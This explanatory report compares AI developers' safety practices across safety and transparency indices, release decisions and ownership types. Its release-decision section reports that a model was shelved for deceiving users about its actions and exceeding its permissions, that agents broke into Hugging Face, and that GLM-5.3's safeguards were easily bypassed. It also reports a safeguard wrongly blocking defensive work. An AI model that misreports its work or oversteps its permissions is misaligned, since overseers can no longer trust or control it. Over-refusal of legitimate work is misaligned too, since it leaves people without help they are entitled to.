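*Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, lists some of the scores. IBM, which is open, came first with 95 points out of 100. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, so scores within the open group differed by as much as 69 points. The average for all 13 companies was 41, so the open group must have averaged more than that and the closed group less. The 12 companies other than IBM averaged about 36, which is still higher than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores. Scores in the closed group also varied, and xAI and Midjourney came last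 with 14 points each.

The index has only five open companies, so one very good score can account for much of the difference in averages. Some companies could also be classified differently. The index counts OpenAI as closed despite gpt-oss, and Mistral as closed because of its flagship at the time. Mistral has since released Large 4, which TechCentral.ie describes as a challenge to the Chinese open-weight models, so Mistral could move to the open group.

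Companies can also gain points on the index for disclosing information that has little to do with severe risks, such as energy use, about which ten of the 13 disclosed nothing. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. The index does show that publishing a model's weights and explaining how the model was made are separate decisions.

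Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that the index doesn't score, publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models along with the weights. Researchers can trace a model's answer back to text it learned from, or repeat part of the training with some of the data removed. Ai2's published safety tests mainly measure whether the models refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. Ai2 is among the most transparent developers about how it builds models, but it doesn't provide dangerous-capability evidence like that OpenAI published for gpt-oss. This omission is less serious because Ai2's models are considerably smaller than the leading open ones.

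European law may encourage some open developers to document less. TechCentral.ie explains that the AI Act exempts truly open-source models from certain documentation duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, so it shouldn't cover the most powerful ones.

### The case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders test a model without asking its developer, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and OpenAI did with its rivals' models. These testers do not face the time limits and publication rules that applied to the outside testers of GPT-5.5. Someone with the weights can repeat a test on the same model years later, examine its internals for the cause of a failure, and publish results that embarrass the developer. OpenAI chose not to train the written reasoning of gpt-oss to look well-behaved, so that researchers could study whether such reasoning reveals misconduct.

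This scrutiny mostly comes after release, so it can't replace tests beforehand. It can still protect people by making them aware of the model's weaknesses or helping the developer make a safer successor.

Open models can also help defenders, as more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter in July 2026. They accepted that open weights have "real and distinct risks", but urged governments not to ban them, because defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. Hugging Face had recently used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. A closed developer could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders special access, but they would then need its approval during an emergency.

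How much attackers gain from open models depends partly on how far those models are behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Developers of closed models therefore have roughly half a year to find flaws and help repair them before open models can exploit them. That is enough time for a well-run software company to update its products, but many hospitals and small businesses take longer.

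The broadest argument for releasing weights is that it spreads power over AI more widely. If a few companies control the only capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government can cut off millions of users by giving one company an order. CNA notes that Zuckerberg has argued against concentrating advanced AI in a small number of companies. He has also suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides, and they don't have to send private data to anyone.

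The strength of this argument depends on who can use the weights in practice. Running a model like Muse Spark Open takes expensive computers, and very few organisations could train one. Everyone else still relies on a handful of developers for the next model, and those developers could stop releasing weights.

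## Who delays, restricts or cancels a release?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions in tests. Anthropic had earlier limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for eleven days. No ranking measures release caution, so outsiders have to judge it from individual decisions like these. These decisions don't show which developer is the most careful, because some developers have had much stronger reasons to hold a model back, and nobody knows how many cancelled releases stayed secret.

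The table lists documented decisions from 2026, with each developer's ownership at the time.

| Developer and ownership | Model and release mode | What was held back | Stated reason | Length | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unlisted public benefit corporation | Claude Mythos Preview, selected users | General access | Ability to build cyberattacks | No end date known | Yes |
| Anthropic, listed public benefit corporation | New advanced models, closed | General release | Safety and security need to catch up | No end date known | Yes |
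| OpenAI, public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | GPT-6 Astra, closed | Full hacking abilities | "Critical" cyber danger level | No end date known | Yes |
| OpenAI, as above | GPT-6.1 Astra, closed | The whole release | Deception and exceeding permissions | Indefinite | Yes |
| Google, subsidiary of a listed company | Gemini 4 Argon, selected users at first | General access at launch | Not established | Not established | Apparently |
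| Meta, listed company | A Muse model | Launch | Safety and security | Not established | Yes, according to Mark Zuckerberg |
| Z.ai, listed company with state investors | GLM-5.3, open weights | The weights | Hacking ability | 11 days | Apparently |
| Moonshot AI, private company | Kimi, open weights | Some uses for cyberattacks | Preventing misuse | Not established | Apparently |
| Anthropic, unlisted public benefit corporation | Claude Fable 5, closed | The whole service | US government order | Not established | No |

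Some of these entries are weak evidence of caution. Business Today reported that Gemini 4 Argon started with restricted access, but a company may also start small because it is short of computing power or wants feedback from a few large customers. Meta's case depends on Zuckerberg's word. According to ETV Bharat, he mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and Meta restraining itself was a helpful example for his argument. Moonshot's limits, reported in Concordia AI's newsletter, apply to how people use Kimi and did not delay a release.

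DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI are missing from the table, but they may still have held models back for safety reasons. Alibaba doesn't release the weights of its strongest Qwen models, perhaps out of caution or perhaps just to sell access. Of the four, only xAI had published a safety framework by mid-2026, so outsiders don't know what test result would make the other three delay a release.

### Giving a model only to selected users

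Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model to trusted defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

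The value of such a head start depends on how quickly competitors catch up. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran its tests, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. If the gap keeps shrinking, the same restriction will give defenders less time to fix vulnerabilities.

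OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical, its highest danger level, for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop a way to attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI released the model but restricted its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in September.

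Such restrictions can last only while the developer keeps the weights, so a staged release of open weights ends with everyone having access.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but disclosed on 28 September that it would not. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the launch had been only days or weeks away. The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

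Internal tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become more deceptive and did not always tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. It had become worse, too, at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", staying within the limits of what it has permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

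OpenAI had partly caused this problem by making GPT-6.1 Astra less prone to "model laziness", the company's term for stopping before a task is complete. An agent that learns to get past obstacles may also learn to treat a missing permission as one. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the choice a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

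The press accounts don't give the model's test scores or the score it needed, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. They attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming who made it. They describe problems with the model's behaviour and don't mention a new danger level under OpenAI's safety framework. So OpenAI released a model that had reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking, but shelved the successor because of its behaviour.

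GPT-6 Astra also had problems with permissions. Mint reports that AISI found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI's published comparison was between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which raises the question of whether a new model must meet a fixed standard or only be no worse than the last one. A fixed standard would be safer, because a series of small declines could each look acceptable when compared only with the previous model.

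The decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially, because it came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those developers. But OpenAI had other products to offer. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, it had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said that more models would follow soon. An agent that ignores its limits and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason not to release it.

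OpenAI plans to find out what caused the decline and keep improving the underlying model, which could become part of a later GPT-6 version. In that case, the cancellation would amount to a delay. The decision concerned public release, and employees may still be able to use the model. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but described the "extremely high bar" as the standard for models it ships to users.

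News reports often mentioned this decision alongside OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, but the two had different causes. Mint reports that the pause followed an incident on 20 September with a different model.

### Z.ai holds back the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights two weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a statement that traeai reproduces, Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would evaluate the model first.

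Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, but wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". The card compares the model with its predecessor and two American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
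| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 improved much more at building attacks than at triggering known flaws, so the last two rows give the stronger reason for concern. CyberGym may also overstate the model's skill, because it uses old flaws in public code, where memory could have helped. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the testing firm Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successes the firm examined in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software.

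Z.ai had no published safety framework as of mid-2026, so its decision to delay the weights was not triggered by a public threshold. It is unclear who in the company made the decision, or whether officials influenced it. The case shows that a developer can hold back weights without a published framework.

Accounts conflict over who could use the model during the delay. Axios reports that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) described the model on 18 August as available through Z.ai's online service, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month. Ordinary customers could evidently use at least some version of GLM-5.3 while Z.ai withheld the weights. Withholding the weights is a reasonable precaution, since a developer can watch for attempts to use a model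 in attacks when it runs on the developer's own servers. The delay probably cost Z.ai little, because anyone who wanted the model had to get it through the company.

Z.ai also published the weights three days ahead of schedule, on 25 August, according to noze's second *GLM-5.3* article. Safety concerns may explain only part of the delay, since some gap between launching a service and publishing the weights is normal. GLM-5.2 was available to subscribers by 13 June, as TensorFeed reported, and CAISI dates its release as an open-weight model to 16 June. If three days is normal for Z.ai, its safety concerns added about eight. Moonshot had planned a gap of similar length, eleven days, for Kimi K3 a month earlier.

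ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai says it used the time for safety evaluations and to make the model harder to misuse. But the model card explains at length how Z.ai ran its performance tests and gives no results from the safety evaluations.

Later tests by outsiders found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular, which has commercial ties to Z.ai's competitors because it tests models for OpenAI and Meta, also found weak safeguards. In its test, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. The delay may still have improved the safeguards, but nobody outside Z.ai can tell without test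 results from before and after it.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after testers had explicitly told it not to. Z.ai released that model, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its limits. The tests were different, though, and copying code is less alarming than using an outside service without permission, as Astra did.

The delay may have helped defenders a little. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings of security flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of these findings and kept the rest under embargo, which gives programmers time to fix a flaw before others learn about it. It published the weights a week later. Some of the flaws may have been fixed by then, but the volunteers who maintain free software would have struggled to fix hundreds of serious ones so quickly.

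Z.ai also attached a condition to the weights. Companies that host the model for others and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. This could stop a large cloud company from offering the model without protections, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads a copy. The review requirement also gives Z.ai some control over its largest potential competitors in hosting the model. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the larger model.

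OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with leading hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He too was commenting on a competitor, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. DeepLearning.AI contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking.

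### When a government stops a release

The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected customers more immediately than most of the voluntary decisions did. It showed how quickly the US government can stop a closed American model. TensorFeed describes a model that "can be switched off by a federal letter in an evening".

Z.ai used the episode to advertise GLM-5.2. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), its pitch was that no company or government can revoke a copy that customers run on their own machines.

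A government that wants to stop an open-weight model has to act before its release. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A Chinese developer that withholds a model to comply with the AI export controls of October 2026 is obeying the law, as Anthropic was, and its decision should not count as voluntary caution.

Some decisions are neither fully voluntary nor ordered by a government. No government is known to have ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but officials had been calling for stronger oversight since the attack on Hugging Face. A company that expects new rules may restrain itself to show that it doesn't need them, or to avoid blame if something goes wrong. Such a decision can still protect people, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without that pressure.

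### Are developers that hold models back more careful?

Anthropic and OpenAI account for four of the eight voluntary decisions in the table. They also make some of the most capable models, so they encounter dangerous new abilities before most other developers do.

It is fairer to compare what developers do with models of similar ability. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, while Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to everyone within two weeks. On this comparison, Anthropic was far more cautious.

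But GLM-5.3 may not be as capable as Mythos Preview. Barry's comparison for Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind the best closed models, which would make it roughly equal to those of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. CAISI judged the older GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.3 is probably somewhere between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.3's ability alone isn't enough to determine what a careful developer should have done with it. The stronger objection to Z.ai's decision is that the company gave up any chance of monitoring users or correcting a mistake.

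Timing also complicates the comparison. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability can keep it from attackers by restricting its model. A later developer can argue that others already have the ability and that defenders have had months to prepare. That argument was partly true for GLM-5.3, but attackers couldn't download Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3's open release still gave them something new.

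The public also sees only some of the decisions. People know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI told a newspaper about it. Reporter.gr calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, but such cases may be less rare than they look. A company can drop a model without announcing it, and has good reasons to keep quiet if the test results are embarrassing.

Late cancellations are also the easiest to notice, but they don't necessarily reflect the most care. A developer that tests for deception throughout training might find a problem months before it sets a launch date, then fix it or start again without outsiders hearing of a delay. OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned launch, so either the problem appeared late or the company kept planning the release after it knew. The developer that tested throughout training would look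 less cautious in a table of cancelled releases, even if its testing were better.

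## Does ownership type predict safety practice?

Ownership type closely matches the ranking in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, but nine companies are too few to show that ownership causes the differences in rank. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two with a legally protected mission, came first and second. Listed companies took the next four places, and unlisted companies without such a mission came last. The previous edition didn't show this neat order, and the ranking could also reflect the companies' countries, how they release their models, or what their founders believe.

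The index doesn't grade any clearly state-linked developer, so it can't show whether such developers behave differently. The table below gives each company's ownership on 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The averages and probabilities below are new calculations from the institute's published scores and letter grades.

| Company | Ownership | Parent's country | Graded flagship | Score | Average grade without governance |
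|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public-benefit mission | United States | Closed | 2.66 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | Public-benefit mission | United States | Closed | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed | United States | Closed | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Meta | Listed | United States | Closed | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | Listed | China | Open-weight | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed | China | Closed | 0.87 | 0.68 |
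| xAI | Unlisted | United States | Closed | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | Unlisted | China | Open-weight | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | Unlisted | France | Open-weight | 0.33 | 0.14 |

xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June, so xAI could also count as listed. It came seventh, between the listed and unlisted companies, so the three types stay in the same order either way.

### What nine scores can show

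Whether a company is publicly listed does not by itself predict its score. The four listed companies average 1.27 and the five unlisted ones 1.28, and the unlisted group includes both the best and the worst scores. Anthropic and xAI were both unlisted American companies with closed flagship models, yet their scores differ by 2.01 points, out of a 2.33-point gap between first and last place. Ownership matches the ranking only after we separate companies with a protected mission from the rest.

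Country and release mode also match the ranking. The five companies with American parents average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. The six with closed flagships average 1.63, and the three with open-weight flagships average 0.56. But the two splits are nearly the same, because all five American companies had closed flagships and Alibaba was the only non-American company that did.

Alibaba is therefore the only company that could help separate the two explanations. It scored almost the same as Z.ai, a Chinese company with an open flagship, and far below the American average, which suggests that country matters more than release mode. But one company is very weak evidence. Comparing open and closed models from the same developer is a better way to judge the effect of openness.

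The three open-weight companies came fifth, eighth and ninth out of nine, and those places add up to 22. If openness had nothing to do with the scores, the three companies would be equally likely to occupy any three of the nine places. Of the 84 possible combinations, only four add up to 22 or more: 5-8-9, 6-7-9, 6-8-9 and 7-8-9. So chance would produce a result this poor or poorer 4.8% of the time.

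The same method works for the other groupings.

| Grouping | Average scores | Chance of a result at least this strong |
|---|---|---|
| US parent or foreign parent | 1.78 and 0.64 | 4 in 126 (3.2%) |
| Closed or open-weight flagship | 1.63 and 0.56 | 4 in 84 (4.8%) |
| Protected mission or none | 2.47 and 0.93 | 1 in 36 (2.8%) |
| Listed or unlisted | 1.27 and 1.28 | 46 in 126 (37%) |

The division into three ownership types looks even more impressive. Two mission labels, four listed labels and three unlisted labels can be assigned to nine companies in 1,260 ways. Each type fills an unbroken run of places in only six of these, so the chance of this happening at random is about 0.5%.

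The Winter 2025 edition shows that this pattern is fragile. Anthropic and OpenAI were already first and second of eight, but the listed companies came third, sixth and eighth, and the unlisted ones fourth, fifth and seventh. The lead of the two mission companies is the only part of the pattern that appears in both editions.

These probabilities also overstate the evidence, because nobody chose the groupings before seeing the scores. Someone who tries five unrelated groupings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of getting at least one false alarm.

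Much of the apparent effect of country also depends on DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last and may be in the index for reasons other than the strength of their models. Without them, the remaining foreign companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, would rank fifth and sixth of seven, and chance would produce a result at least that poor 19% of the time.

### Does a legally protected mission help?

The strongest ownership hypothesis is that companies take more care when their legal structure lets them put safety ahead of profit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further, proposing that the main AI labs become not-for-profit organisations with a social purpose and collective ownership. It cites research suggesting that such organisations respond better to people's needs and to environmental problems than ordinary companies do, but it doesn't test whether they develop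 AI more safely. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has this structure, since both have outside investors.

The Future of Life Institute grades company structure directly, through an indicator called Company Structure and Mandate. It assesses whether a company's legal form, ownership and duties to shareholders would let it put safety first when that costs money, and whether it has made legally binding commitments. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are long, but those for Google DeepMind, Meta and the four companies outside the United States contain little more than "For-profit company". The indicator therefore leaves out differences that could matter, such as Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta or the state investors in Z.ai.

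OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a legal mission can constrain a company. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed freeing its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. Critics argued that this was illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, after this outside pressure, the chairman of the nonprofit's board announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The nonprofit structure gave outsiders a way to influence OpenAI that they would not have had with an ordinary company, but the case doesn't show that it made OpenAI test its models more carefully.

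In early 2026, Anthropic also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The refusal fits the company's stated purpose, but its founders could have made the same choice at an ordinary company they controlled.

Other evidence suggests that legal missions can be weak. While its mission was in force, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, and large enough majorities of its shareholders can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. xAI gave up its mission altogether. According to the institute, it became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with the purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment, and quietly ended this status in May 2024, but continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025. A legal mission provides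 much less protection if the people who control a company can remove it unnoticed.

Anthropic and OpenAI's top two places in the index are weaker evidence than they seem. If we had named the two companies in advance, they would have taken those places by chance once in 36 times. But both are American, and the American companies mostly score well. Among the five American companies, a randomly chosen pair would take the top two places once in ten times, which isn't very surprising.

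Other rankings also put Anthropic and OpenAI on top. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers gave Anthropic's framework 34% and OpenAI's 33%. G42 came third with 24%, although SaferAI had helped write its framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Anthropic second with 80.0%.

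These results make it more likely that Anthropic and OpenAI have better documented practices than most of their competitors. But they add little to the case for legal missions, because each study measures the same two companies. Wang and colleagues also scored a third public benefit corporation, Inflection AI, at 36.7%. Inflection later failed to publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. With Inflection included, the mission companies in that study average 67%, compared with about 53% for the listed companies and 40% for the other unlisted ones. The last two figures are approximate because one published score appears to be a misprint.

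Part of the link between special legal structures and high rankings in the AI Safety Index is circular, because the institute gives credit for legal structure. The effect is small, though, since company structure is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If the panel had weighted the four equally, raising a company from an F to an A on structure alone would have added 0.17 points to its overall score, less than OpenAI's 0.27-point lead over Google DeepMind.

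Dropping the whole governance domain hardly changes the ranking either. The last column of the first table averages the other five letter grades, and the only change in order is that Z.ai and Alibaba tie. OpenAI's lead shrinks to 0.12 points on this measure, but letter grades are less precise than the overall scores. Working backwards from the overall scores gives OpenAI about 2.3 points without governance and Google DeepMind about 2.0. The remaining grades still partly reflect governance, because the panel also considers who makes decisions about risk when it grades safety frameworks.

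### Other explanations for the ranking

Home-country law could explain why American companies score higher, but it can't explain all the differences between companies. China's testing rules mostly concern content, and the institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, the subject of three of the four governance indicators. Yet the gap between American and foreign companies is just as large without the governance domain. Mistral came last despite being subject to the EU's AI Act, and xAI did much worse than its American competitors. The top three companies were already in the same order in Summer 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. Most of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored are American, and the American companies' scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%.

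A company with less capable models may have less reason to test them for severe dangers. This fits the low scores of DeepSeek and Mistral. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum also publishes guidance to help its members keep such commitments, so membership may have raised their scores.

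However, companies with more advanced models do not do better on every measure. In SaferAI's scores for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, G42 got 38%, Microsoft 25% and Nvidia 23%. Google DeepMind got 12% and Meta 15%, despite having more advanced models than G42 or Nvidia. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Being near the frontier probably makes a company more likely to test for dangerous capabilities, but it can also give the company more to hide from competitors.

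Money and staff help a company write long reports and hire testers. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy. But wealth can't explain the top of the ranking, since Anthropic has scored higher than Google and Meta. Alibaba is also a large listed company and got a D-. xAI failed even though its sale to SpaceX in February 2026 valued it at about $250 billion. Apple, among the world's richest companies, came last in the study by Wang and colleagues. Serious testing probably requires a minimum amount of money, but a company with more than that still has to choose to spend it on safety.

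The founders' beliefs fit the top three places better than legal structure does. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that the three leading AI companies were all founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It suggests that the values of leaders and employees may produce more safety research than commercial incentives alone would. This explanation applies to Google DeepMind, which has no protected mission. It could also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have one, because founders who worry about AI are more likely to set up an unusual legal structure, in which case the structure itself might have little effect. At the other end of the ranking, the panel called Mistral the company most dismissive of severe risks.

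The evidence for this explanation is partly circular too, because the index gives credit when leaders acknowledge extreme risks in public. Leaders' beliefs are also clearly not enough to ensure safe practice. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and personally supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, yet the panel saw a gap between his statements and xAI's conduct. It also criticized the gap between the public safety messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and Google's conduct on regulation.

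xAI is a problem for most of these explanations. It is American, has closed flagships and plenty of money, develops advanced models, and has a founder who says he fears AI. On those grounds it should have scored well. The absence of a protected mission might explain why it didn't, but Google DeepMind and Meta lack one as well and scored much higher. The panel's criticisms of xAI concern something more basic, the apparent lack of a real safety team and of any link between test results and release decisions.

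Customers may also influence how much a company discloses. The top three companies in the transparency index were IBM and two smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, all of which mainly sell to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model has good reason to ask how the model was made, and can switch suppliers if it gets no answer. Amazon also focuses on business customers but scored only 39 out of 100, slightly below average. All four companies prepared their own transparency reports for the index, which tends to raise scores, so the effect of business customers is uncertain. Another company said it didn't take part because it focuses on businesses.

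Finally, the ranking depends on what the raters measure. In the broader transparency index, Anthropic came only fourth and OpenAI was lower. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Companies can also improve their scores by responding to the raters. After the transparency index team sent out its first results, companies corrected or added information and gained an average of nearly ten points.

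The choice of index can change the ranking considerably, but it can't easily explain why xAI and Mistral do badly in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index. For the top three in the AI Safety Index, the best explanation is probably that their founders took severe risks seriously, their advanced models made those risks harder to ignore, and they had enough money to address them. The legal missions may have helped, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

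### What happened when nuclear plants changed owners

The major comparisons of AI developers don't test ownership directly. Wang and colleagues group companies by industry association membership and by when they signed the commitments. The transparency index groups them by openness, customers, country and participation in the EU's code of practice. It leaves out nonprofit and academic developers because "their practices naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". That may be true, but the index can't test it without including those developers.

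The American nuclear industry offers a better test because many plants changed owners. For decades, price-regulated utilities owned all of the country's commercial reactors. From the late 1990s, they sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies that competed to sell electricity. According to Hausman's working paper *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2011), some policymakers feared that companies seeking maximum profit would ignore safety, while others expected the new owners to manage the reactors better and work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns.

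Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between plants and industry-wide trends. For example, if incidents fell by 30% at the sold reactors and by 20% at the rest, only the additional fall could be an effect of the sale. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants also produced more electricity. Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, gives a plausible reason: managers in a competitive market had an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

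Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed the size of the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found much smaller and less statistically significant effects on unplanned emergency shutdowns, a main measure of reactor safety. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales don't seem to have made the reactors more dangerous.

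Bier, Joosten and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a broader study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which covered American airlines and railways and British nuclear power after deregulation. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, they found no evidence of widespread safety lapses, and long-term airline and railway safety improved.

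These results count against the simple view that a stronger profit motive always makes a company less safe. But there are several reasons why they may not apply to AI:

- The nuclear study compared two kinds of business, regulated utilities and competitive power companies. It did not compare profit-seeking companies with nonprofits or state-owned bodies.
- An emergency shutdown immediately costs the owner of a reactor money. When someone misuses an AI model, most of the harm may fall on people who have no relationship with the developer.
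- A federal regulator inspected the reactors before and after the sales and could close a dangerous plant. AI developers face much less inspection, so a careless owner would have more freedom to cut tests.
- The new owners often ran more reactors than the old ones, so experience may have improved safety as much as the profit motive did.

Profit can encourage safety at AI developers when accidents are expensive for the owner. A company that loses business customers after every serious failure has a stronger reason to test than one whose failures mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

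### Changes within AI companies over time

We can try a rough version of Hausman's method on AI companies, because several have changed ownership since 2025. The table shows how the AI Safety Index scores changed between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026.

| Company | Change in ownership between the editions | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | SpaceX bought it, February 2026 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | −0.24 |
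| Meta | None | +0.22 |
| Anthropic | None | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | None | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | None | −0.07 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek | None | −0.55 |

The two companies that changed ownership lost 0.38 points on average, and the other six lost 0.09. The ownership changes may not explain this gap, because DeepSeek's score fell the most and its ownership didn't change. Z.ai's drop was between those of the other two Chinese companies, so going public doesn't seem to have made much difference.

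In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Critics feared the change would weaken that control. OpenAI's score rose by 0.21 between Summer and Winter 2025, but Google DeepMind's rose by 0.32 with no change in ownership, so the restructuring probably didn't cause OpenAI's increase. A few months may also be too short for a new legal structure to affect how a company tests its models.

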